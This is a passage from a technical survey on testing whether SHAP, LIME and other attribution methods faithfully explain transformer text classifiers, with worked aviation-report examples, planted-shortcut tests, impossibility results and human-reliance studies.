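For the override, the SHAP values of 0.65 and 0.25 have a correlation of 0.98 with the changes across all four possible removals, including removing nothing. For the rule "smoke AND cockpit", no pair of scores can reach a correlation above 0.82. This limit is the square root of the best linear model's R². That R² was 0.67 for a two-word rule and 0.27 for a four-word rule, so even the best scores for a four-word rule would have a correlation of only 0.52.

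Guo and colleagues train a network to produce explanations that score well on this correlation, and report the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks. To justify this approach, they prove that one set of scores can be the best on all ten measures. The proof assumes that some set of scores is the best for every choice of removed words. This assumption fails if a report satisfies two rules at once.

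Suppose a report is urgent if it contains "smoke" and "cockpit" or "fire" and "engine", and one report contains all four words. Removing "smoke" and "cockpit" doesn't change the label because the other rule still applies, but removing "fire" and "cockpit" disables both rules. For the scores to predict this, "fire" must have a higher score than "smoke". But removing "fire" and "engine" also changes nothing, while removing "smoke" and "engine" disables both rules, so "smoke" must have a higher score than "fire". No scores can satisfy both conditions. Overlapping rules are common in hybrids, so a builder shouldn't treat a high score on such measures as the ground truth.

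### Retraining and training on masked text

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a test called ROAR, which avoids unfamiliar texts by removing the top-ranked words from the training data and training a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed words were important. Madsen and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to text, removing tokens in several rounds. According to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), they found that how well an explanation method performs depends on the task.

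Retraining takes a lot of compute. Comparing SHAP, LIME and a random order at five levels of removal, with five seeds each, takes 75 training runs. The builder also has to explain every training text. With 40,000 texts and LIME's default of 5,000 altered copies per text, that is 200 million classifier calls, or about 56 hours at 1,000 texts a second.

Retraining also tests a different model. An aviation classifier retrained without "smoke" could learn to rely on "fumes" or "haze" and be almost as accurate as before. "Smoke" would then appear unimportant, even if the original transformer depended on it. Retraining measures whether the removed words carried information that the rest of the text lacks. This is useful for understanding the data, but it doesn't explain why the existing classifier marked a report as urgent.

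Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) suggested masking random words during fine-tuning instead, so that the classifier has already been trained on incomplete texts like those in the test. This takes only one training run, and the model tested is the one people will actually use. However, it can't help with a classifier that is already in use. It also changes the model to make it easier to test, so the builder has to check that accuracy on complete texts hasn't fallen.

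When Bastings and colleagues used LIME on BERT, they found that replacing words with the unknown-word token usually gave better explanations than replacing them with BERT's mask token. They suggest this is because fine-tuning had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Deleting the words gave worse results on average than either replacement.

Removal tests of the rule part of a hybrid are as valid on altered texts as on real ones, because a rule such as "smoke AND cockpit" has an exact output for every string of words.

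### Planted shortcuts

Another solution is to build a classifier for which the right explanation is known. Bastings and colleagues do this by planting a shortcut, a simple pattern of tokens that determines the label:

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the data, and choose a rule that links them to the labels.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Add these copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.
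3. For rules with two tokens, also insert one of them alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicts anything by itself.
4. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
5. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than chance.
6. Explain the first model's predictions and check whether the planted tokens are at the top.

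The fifth step makes the planted tokens a reliable answer to check explanations against. The BERT models trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Planting the shortcut lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another token is also present, much as "smoke" counts in the aviation rule only if "cockpit" also appears. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first for BERT, or in the top two when the shortcut used a pair. Each cell lists the results for short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order.

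| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |

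Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real text. The version in the table used mask tokens as the baseline and explained logits. "Gradient length" is the overall size of the gradient for each token. This method beat the more complex ones here, but its scores are never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against a class.

LIME found single planted tokens almost perfectly, but when two were planted it often missed one. Its score of 0.59 for pairs in Wikipedia comments is poor, since a method that always found exactly one of the two tokens would score 0.5. With only 100 copies, the default in the Interpreto library, LIME ranked a single planted token first in 67% of the Wikipedia comments. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 3,000 made little difference.

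The ranking of methods doesn't carry over to other networks. On an LSTM, gradient × input found every planted token, while gradient length found only about half of the tokens in most of the two-token tests. Each result comes from one training run, and Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. A builder therefore has to run the test on their own architecture and explanation settings.

### Using a known rule as the planted answer

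The logic of a hybrid's rules is known, so its builder can first test LIME or SHAP on one of them. If either method explains the rule "smoke AND cockpit" on its own, those two words should rank first and second in every report where the rule fires. Any other result would suggest a software error, too few samples or a badly chosen unit of text.

The rule is not a reliable answer for the transformer, though, because the transformer may never have learned to use "cockpit". An explanation that ranks the word tenth could then be correct. To test explanations of the transformer, the builder has to train a copy with a planted rule. They could choose three words that never occur in the reports, such as "kestrel", "juniper" and "walrus", and add reports that contain them. "Kestrel" with "walrus" would mean urgent, "juniper" with "walrus" would mean not urgent, and any of the three alone would mean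 nothing. The copy should pass the same accuracy checks as the models above before the builder explains it.

Even a perfect result has limits, because it comes from a copy of the classifier and the planted words are unusually strong, clear signals. A method that misses them will probably also miss subtler patterns, but finding them doesn't guarantee that it would find a weak cue spread over several common words.

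### Comparisons on transformer classifiers

Recent studies mostly use removal tests to compare explanation methods. Eggen and colleagues tested explanations of BERT on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AG News). Their own method, in the second row, computes Shapley values from attention weights and gradients. Each pair of figures gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

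| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| Attention only | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Random order | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |

All three methods clearly beat a random order, and attention alone was the weakest. On IMDb, the method that ranks best depends on which measure a paper reports. Attention with gradients was better at finding words whose removal lowers the score, while SHAP was better at finding words that preserve the score on their own. The 95% intervals on this dataset are about ±0.002, so sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement.

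Zhou and colleagues compared SHAP's partition explainer with integrated gradients on 200 medical studies. They removed words with positive and negative scores separately, because the effects would cancel if both kinds were removed together. The two methods performed almost equally well, with an AOPC of 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. They also had GPT-4o choose which tokens to mask, look at the classifier's outputs and assign the scores. This method's AOPC was at most 0.029, and it cost about a dollar per text.

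Firmawan and Darnoto, in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, fine-tuned four transformers on IMDb reviews and, separately, on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. The table gives the average change in confidence, in %, after masking the five highest-ranked tokens.

| Model | IMDb: SHAP | IMDb: attention | Tweets: SHAP | Tweets: attention |
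|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP beat attention in every case, and both did worse on tweets. Firmawan and Darnoto conclude that explanations become less faithful when the domain changes. But each domain had its own fine-tuned model, so no model was explained on texts from an unfamiliar domain. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, and a prediction of "not hate speech" may depend on the absence of certain words. Masking the words that are present would then barely change the prediction, even if the explanation were good.

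The four models classified 85.1% to 91.3% of the tweets correctly, less than the 94.2% that a program would have achieved by always answering "not hate speech". The study also used only one training seed and no random control, and it counted both rises and falls in confidence as evidence of faithfulness.

Firmawan and Darnoto also ranked the words of 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand". They report rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP and 0.36 to 0.47 for attention. Their formula compares SHAP with attention, which would give one figure per model, not two. The figures may therefore compare the rankings from the two domains instead. In that case, a low correlation could be correct, because a model trained to find hate speech should respond to different words from one trained on film reviews.

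### Passages marked by people

Another comparison checks whether an explanation highlights the passages that people consider important. Rawal and colleagues did this for a RoBERTa model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. They calculated how reliably each explanation method ranked the passages people had marked above the others, giving longer passages more weight. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

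| Method | Overlap with marked passages |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb, their own method | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.47 |

This measures plausibility. Rawal and colleagues point out that it reflects agreement with law students' judgement and not necessarily better explanations. If the model relied on a judge's name, a faithful explanation would highlight the name and score lower for it.

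An explanation can match human highlights better than another and still score lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention scored 0.417 for agreement with human highlights, compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random words. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 compared with 0.129 for attention.

Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, found a similar conflict in explanations of a German BERT model that uses an assessor's notes to predict how much care a person needs. The researchers combined the explanations of many predictions into lists of important phrases for each area of life, such as mobility. One researcher judged 87% of the phrases from integrated gradients to be correctly assigned, the highest share for any method. But when the team removed words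 according to the same combined scores, integrated gradients did about as well as a random order.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, was clearly the best method in tests on individual predictions. Removing every token still left an F1 of about 0.35. The team attribute this to the length of the text, an effect that an explanation can't show if it scores only words.

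### When explanations disagree

SHAP and LIME often rank features differently for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. In Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues (2026), *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, the two methods' top-ten lists had an average overlap score of 0.651, or about eight shared features. That study used tables of computer-memory data and a different type of network. Conflicts can be sharper on text, as in a film-review sentence from Bastings and colleagues where gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token and LIME gave it the lowest.

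Two methods can also do equally well in a removal test while scoring most words differently. In the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients had almost identical AOPC, but their word scores had a correlation of only 0.367. SHAP's settings may explain part of the difference. The partition explainer used only 86 altered copies of a 512-token text, too few to separate all the tokens, so many neighbouring tokens must have shared credit.

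A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, and the cheapest checks come first:

- Do both methods explain the same function, output and class, with the same units and baseline?
- Do two runs of LIME with different seeds disagree as much as LIME and SHAP do? If so, the cause may be sampling error.
- What happens to the score when only the disputed word is removed? If SHAP ranks "cockpit" second and LIME ranks "diverted" second, two extra classifier calls show which deletion matters more.
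- Do the disputed words belong to the same rule? LIME's default kernel gives the words of an AND rule higher scores than SHAP does, so their order relative to other words can differ even with unlimited samples.

Choosing whichever explanation looks more sensible would replace a test of faithfulness with one of plausibility.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME doesn't prove that their explanations are correct, because the methods share several weaknesses. Both rely on altered texts, so if the classifier reacts oddly to missing words, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. Both give one score per word, which doesn't show whether a rule needs both of its words or just one. Both miss the contribution of a rule feature that the program doesn't recompute for each altered copy. A planted rule is better evidence because the right answer is known without relying on either method.

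### A minimum protocol

A builder can cover the main problems by testing about 200 texts whose final label came from the transformer. Texts whose label came from an overriding rule don't need this test because they have a rule trace.

1. **Seeds.** Explain each text with SHAP once and with LIME under five seeds, and report how much the top-ranked words change. If the chosen version of SHAP uses random samples, repeat it too.
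2. **Controls.** Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency at several levels of removal for the top-ranked words, the bottom-ranked words and ten random orders. Report the lead over the random orders with a confidence interval.
3. **Two baselines.** Do this once by deleting words and once by masking them, so that at least one test differs from the method's own way of removing words.
4. **One planted rule.** Train a copy of the transformer with a two-word shortcut, confirm that the copy uses it, and report how often each method ranks both words at the top.

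With five levels of removal, the second and third steps take about 88,000 classifier calls, or a minute and a half at 1,000 texts a second. Generating the explanations takes 5.1 million calls, or 85 minutes, nearly all of them for LIME. The fourth step adds a training run and another set of explanations.

If the top-ranked words beat random ones under only one baseline, the result may depend on how the classifier reacts to that kind of alteration. The builder should then try masked training or another explanation method before showing the scores to analysts. If a method can't find the planted pair, the builder shouldn't use its scores to argue that the transformer ignores a particular combination of words.

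## What attributions cannot establish

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not answer an analyst's question. For example, SHAP gives the AND rule and the OR rule identical scores. More samples don't change this, and they don't remove the more general limits that researchers have proved.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often read an attribution as a prediction: if a feature has a high score, changing it should change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such predictions may be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

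- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the scores add up to the model's output minus the base value.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Suppose a classifier has one feature, a rule's count of the warning words in a report, and turns that count into a score. The report has three warning words and the baseline has none. Because there is only one feature, completeness means its attribution must be the score for three words minus the score for none. The table gives three invented classifiers of this kind.

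| Warning words | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 (the report) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Attribution** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, but a fourth warning word raises A's score and lowers B's. C's attribution is 0, but this does not mean that C ignores warning words, because adding or removing one changes its score exactly as it changes A's.

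The theorem requires a feature that takes many values, a baseline that includes values outside the range in question, and a model flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Neural networks have this flexibility, but attributions are reliable for linear models because they lack it.

Under these conditions, suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. If their method is right at least 80% of the time for every model where the output rises, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models where the output falls. They would do equally well by ignoring the attribution and answering "raises" at random 80% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, treating Shapley values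 near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still do well on the models people train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then asked both questions about small changes to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. LIME's good results may not carry over to text, because the version tested added a little noise to each number, whereas LIME for text deletes whole words, often many at once.

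The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting words either, because a word is only present or absent. But SHAP has a similar weakness on text. It averages a word's contribution over all orders of adding the words. In a text of M words, the word comes last in 1/M of the orders, and only those orders measure the effect of deleting it from the full text. Deleting "cockpit" from a full 100-word report therefore gets 1% of the weight, and the other 99% goes to versions of the report with more words missing.

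An analyst who wants to know whether "cockpit" kept a report in the urgent queue can instead test this directly, by deleting the word or replacing it with "flight deck" and running the classifier once. Testing every combination of deletions for ten words takes 1,024 runs, about a fifth of LIME's default number.

Numerical features take more work to test because they have many possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random tests would show whether a model responds to a feature, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. By their formula, five tests are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Ten features changing together require about 20,000 tests. Direct testing is practical for a specific question about a few features, but not for exploring everything a model might do.

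### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a different objection, that exact SHAP values can rank features in the wrong order. We can translate one of its counterexamples, a function of four yes/no features, into an aviation setting. Three classifiers vote on whether a report is urgent. A second analyst reads the report if exactly two vote yes and it concerns a passenger flight.

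Suppose all three classifiers vote yes on a report about a passenger flight. Because they agree, there is no second reading and the output is 0. The type of flight makes no difference, since the same votes on a cargo flight would also give 0, but changing any one vote would trigger a second reading. Yet SHAP gives the type of flight a score of 0.17 and each vote only −0.12.

The calculation assumes an unknown feature is equally likely to be yes or no. The table gives the chance of a second reading as the votes, which are all yes, become known.

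| Votes known | Flight type unknown | Passenger flight known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The type of flight is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its SHAP value is the average of the last column, 0.17. All four SHAP values must add up to the output minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16 = −0.19. This leaves −0.36 for the three votes, or −0.12 each.

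While any vote is unknown, learning that the flight is a passenger flight doubles the chance of a second reading. SHAP includes that effect in the score, even though the effect disappears once every vote is known.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. For five features, their formula guarantees only 15 functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, out of about 4.3 billion possible. They describe such bounds as loose and leave the real frequency as an open question.

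### Smallest sufficient sets

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines relevance in terms of sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if the output stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever happens to the others. It is a smallest sufficient set if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest sufficient set. In the voting example, the only such set consists of the three votes, so the type of flight is irrelevant.

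These sets distinguish the two rules that SHAP could not tell apart. The table describes a report containing both words, and its last row uses the override from earlier sections with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Function | SHAP: "smoke" / "cockpit" | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| "smoke" AND "cockpit" | 0.5 / 0.5 | {smoke, cockpit} |
| "smoke" OR "cockpit" | 0.5 / 0.5 | {smoke} and {cockpit} |
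| Override's decision | 1 / 0 | {smoke} |

An analyst can read each set as a rule, such as "if the report contains *smoke*, the output is 1". The OR rule has two sets because either word alone is enough. For the override, "cockpit" isn't necessary for the decision, even though it would appear in the rule trace.

Marques-Silva and Huang also define the smallest sets of features that can change the output. Changing either word is enough under the AND rule, but both must change under the OR rule. This list is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have taken a report out of the queue.

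For a rule, a program can often find these sets by reading the rule's conditions. For a transformer, it may have to try every combination of the remaining words. Proving that two words guarantee the output for a 20-word report could take 262,144 classifier runs, or over four minutes at 1,000 runs a second. For a 40-word report, it would take almost nine years at the same rate. A set also fails if even one odd combination of the remaining words changes the output, so a transformer's smallest sufficient set could include most of the report and be of little use to the analyst.

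### Replies to the critique

One reply is that the counterexamples depend on how the calculation removes a feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists several choices, including a fixed value, random values from the feature's whole range, and values that fit the other features.

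The choice of background changes the scores in the voting example. If the background contains only passenger flights, the type of flight never changes and its score is 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want. But if every removed feature becomes "no", much as deletion removes words from a text, the type of flight gets 0.25 and each vote gets −0.08, which puts the ranking even further from their standard. We can choose a better background here only because we already know which features are irrelevant.

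A defender of SHAP could also reject the standard. The type of flight affects second readings in general, and SHAP measures its average effect as the other facts become known. On this view, the score is correct, though few analysts would look for that average when examining a single report.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the definition of removal rather than Shapley values themselves. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with a yes/no test:

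v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise

In the voting example, v is 1 only when all three votes are known. Each vote therefore gets a score of 1/3 and the type of flight gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

The correction doesn't distinguish AND from OR, though, because the scores are still Shapley values and each word still gets 0.5. A builder who needs to know how the words combine has to look at the sufficient sets. The corrected scores also take a lot of computation. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some types of logic circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently.

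They also tried a change that takes less computation, which is to run the usual SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 if the prediction matches the one for the original input and 0 otherwise. On 112 inputs to six small decision trees from earlier critiques, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. Those trees had more than two possible outputs. When the output is only yes or no, the new function is either the old one or its reverse, so the scores can change sign but not size, and the voting example would still have the wrong ranking.

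The critics object to the standard software as strongly as before. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up existing implementations of SHAP where rigour is the top priority. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a function in which one feature determines the output by itself but gets a SHAP score of 0, while an irrelevant feature gets −0.5. The first feature scores 0 because learning its value sometimes raises the average output and sometimes lowers it, and these effects cancel out.

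Their 2026 overview also covers explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour instead of its internal logic. A builder could apply these to a transformer, but a set of features that determines the output for every sampled text may not determine it for a text outside the sample.

### Transformers and additive scores

SHAP and LIME give each word one number, and people naturally add the numbers up. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is poorly suited to transformers. In an additive function, each word has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights. The paper proves that a transformer of the type it studies can't represent such a function, except in trivial cases.

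The proof uses a text that repeats one word. An additive model that gives "smoke" a weight of 0.5 outputs 0.5 for "smoke", 1 for "smoke smoke" and 1.5 for "smoke smoke smoke". In a transformer, attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' numbers, with weights that sum to 1. The average of identical tokens is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives all three texts the same output. More layers don't change this, because each one receives identical tokens and produces identical ones.

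The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position and would make the repeated tokens differ. Leemann and colleagues accept that a transformer with these embeddings could distinguish the texts in theory, but argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. The proof also assumes that the text contains only the repeated token. BERT normally adds a special token at the start, and each extra "smoke" reduces that token's share of the average, so the output can change.

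The evidence about real transformers therefore comes from experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with known weights and trained standard models on them, including BERT and GPT-2. They then tested the models on texts that repeated the word "perfect" different numbers of times. The transformers' outputs barely changed, whereas simple fully connected networks learned the linear relationship between repetitions and output. This is a harsh test, because a random text of about 15 words almost never repeats a single word throughout. But additive models also fitted the transformers' outputs poorly on the generated texts.

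Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The value v is the logit the token would produce alone, and the importance s controls how much it counts beside other tokens:

logit = Σ αᵢ × vᵢ, where αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Suppose "smoke" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0. In "the smoke", the weight of "smoke" is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88, so the logit is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 2.7. A single score for "the" could not show that it is mildly positive alone but hardly matters next to a word of higher importance.

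When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But in a deletion test of word rankings on three transformers, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM had the same average score. SHAP can therefore rank words well even where the sum of its values doesn't predict the output well.

SLALOM can't represent a rule like "smoke AND cockpit" either, because it averages word values, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The invented aviation transformer has logits of −2.2 with neither word, −1.4 with "cockpit", 0.4 with "smoke" and 2.2 with both. Adding the two words' separate effects to the baseline gives −2.2 + 0.8 + 2.6 = 1.2 for both words. SLALOM would predict even less than 1.2, because averaging reduces each word's effect when the other is present. Here the transformer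 reacts to the combination, which separate word scores can't account for, whether each word has one score or two.

### Features that carry the same information

A ranking can also depend on which of several equally good models the builder trained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, and a stable ranking keeps the same order across all the equally good models. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the result.

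The core of the proof compares two equally accurate trained models, one that relies more on feature A and one that relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it isn't stable. Using the same ranking for both would be unfaithful to one of them, unless the ranking left A and B unordered.

Hybrids with rule features are likely to have this problem. A flag for "smoke AND cockpit" overlaps with the embedding, so retraining with another seed could move credit from one to the other. A low rank for the flag may therefore reflect only the current model, and it doesn't show that the rule is useless.

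### Cues that nobody suspected

Builders often hope that explanations will reveal spurious cues, patterns that predict the label in the data but have nothing to do with the task. In the classic success, LIME found such cues in the header words of newsgroup posts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious cue when nobody knows what to look for.

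Researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and confirmed that adding the cue usually changed the prediction. They then compared the explanations with those of clean models. The four gradient-based attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but were much less reliable for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. On images without the cue, there was no clear sign in the explanations that anything was wrong with the model.

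False alarms were also common. In a task of estimating age from hand X-rays, the methods often highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. Such an explanation could lead an analyst to reject a sound model.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 4. With SmoothGrad, a gradient method, it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. SmoothGrad made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a model depends on a concept chosen in advance.

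*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, and text differs from images in ways that could make such cues easier or harder to detect.

A single strange word is the easiest case. Like the hospital tag, it has a definite location, and LIME found single planted words almost every time in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. But an explanation can only reveal the word if the text being explained contains it. If a cue appears in 1% of reports and an analyst reads 50 randomly chosen explanations, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes it. The analyst must also recognise the word as a problem, which is easier when "posting" is treated as evidence of atheism than when an airline's name appears in a list of important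 words, where it might seem reasonable.

Other cues in text have no single location. A classifier may respond to a report's length, to capital letters, or to the formal style of one group of authors, and word scores either spread such cues thinly over the whole text or miss them. The German care classifier, for example, apparently used the length of the notes. A classifier can also respond to the absence of a phrase, and neither LIME nor SHAP scores a word that isn't there.

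Someone can also deliberately build a model so that its SHAP and LIME explanations are misleading. Lopardo and colleagues list such attacks among the known weaknesses of post hoc methods.

A builder can look for unsuspected cues without explanations by comparing the classifier's errors across airlines, aircraft types, report lengths and groups of authors. If the classifier misses urgent reports from one airline twice as often as those from other airlines, that is a reason to investigate, regardless of the word scores. If the airline's name is the suspected cue, swapping it in a few hundred reports will show directly whether the classifier depends on it.

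## How explanations affect trust and decisions

A faithful explanation can still lead to a worse decision. An analyst who sees "smoke" highlighted may accept the label "urgent" without noticing that, according to the report, there was no smoke. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help, and the answer depends on what the experimenters measure.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

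Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which they can measure by how often a person's final answer matches the system's. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Suppose an analyst checks 100 aviation reports without explanations and 100 similar ones with them, and the classifier labels 80 reports in each batch correctly. These counts are invented.

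| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Final answers that are correct | 72 | 78 |

There are only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer, and the first total is 60 + 12 = 72. Explanations made the analyst accept more of both the right and the wrong labels. Accuracy improved because most labels were right, so the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But acceptance of wrong labels rose from 40% to 70%, and the analyst would have got even more answers correct, 80, by accepting every label unread.

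Many experiments ask people to answer once before they see the advice and once after. This gives two more measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Appropriate reliance requires high scores on both.

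### Three controlled studies

Even data scientists misread attribution charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted people's incomes, then surveyed 197. The charts came from SHAP or from a generalised additive model, whose curves a person can read directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. The data scientists trusted both tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An aviation analyst without statistical training is unlikely to do better.

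*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants studied some inputs with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new ones. They repeated this after seeing explanations of the studied inputs. They saw no explanations during the test, because an explanation can reveal the answer. In a second type of test, they predicted how the model would classify an edited copy of an input.

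Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on tables of personal data, and few clearly improved people's predictions. LIME improved them by about 11 percentage points on the tables. On the reviews, its effect was about 1 point, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

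*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice. People judged reviews of beer and books, or answered law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for some of the review groups was a set of words highlighted by LIME. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not improve it further. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. A builder should therefore compare explanations with a display of the classifier's confidence, which needs no extra computation.

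### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. That trust is useful only if the system deserves it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to performance.

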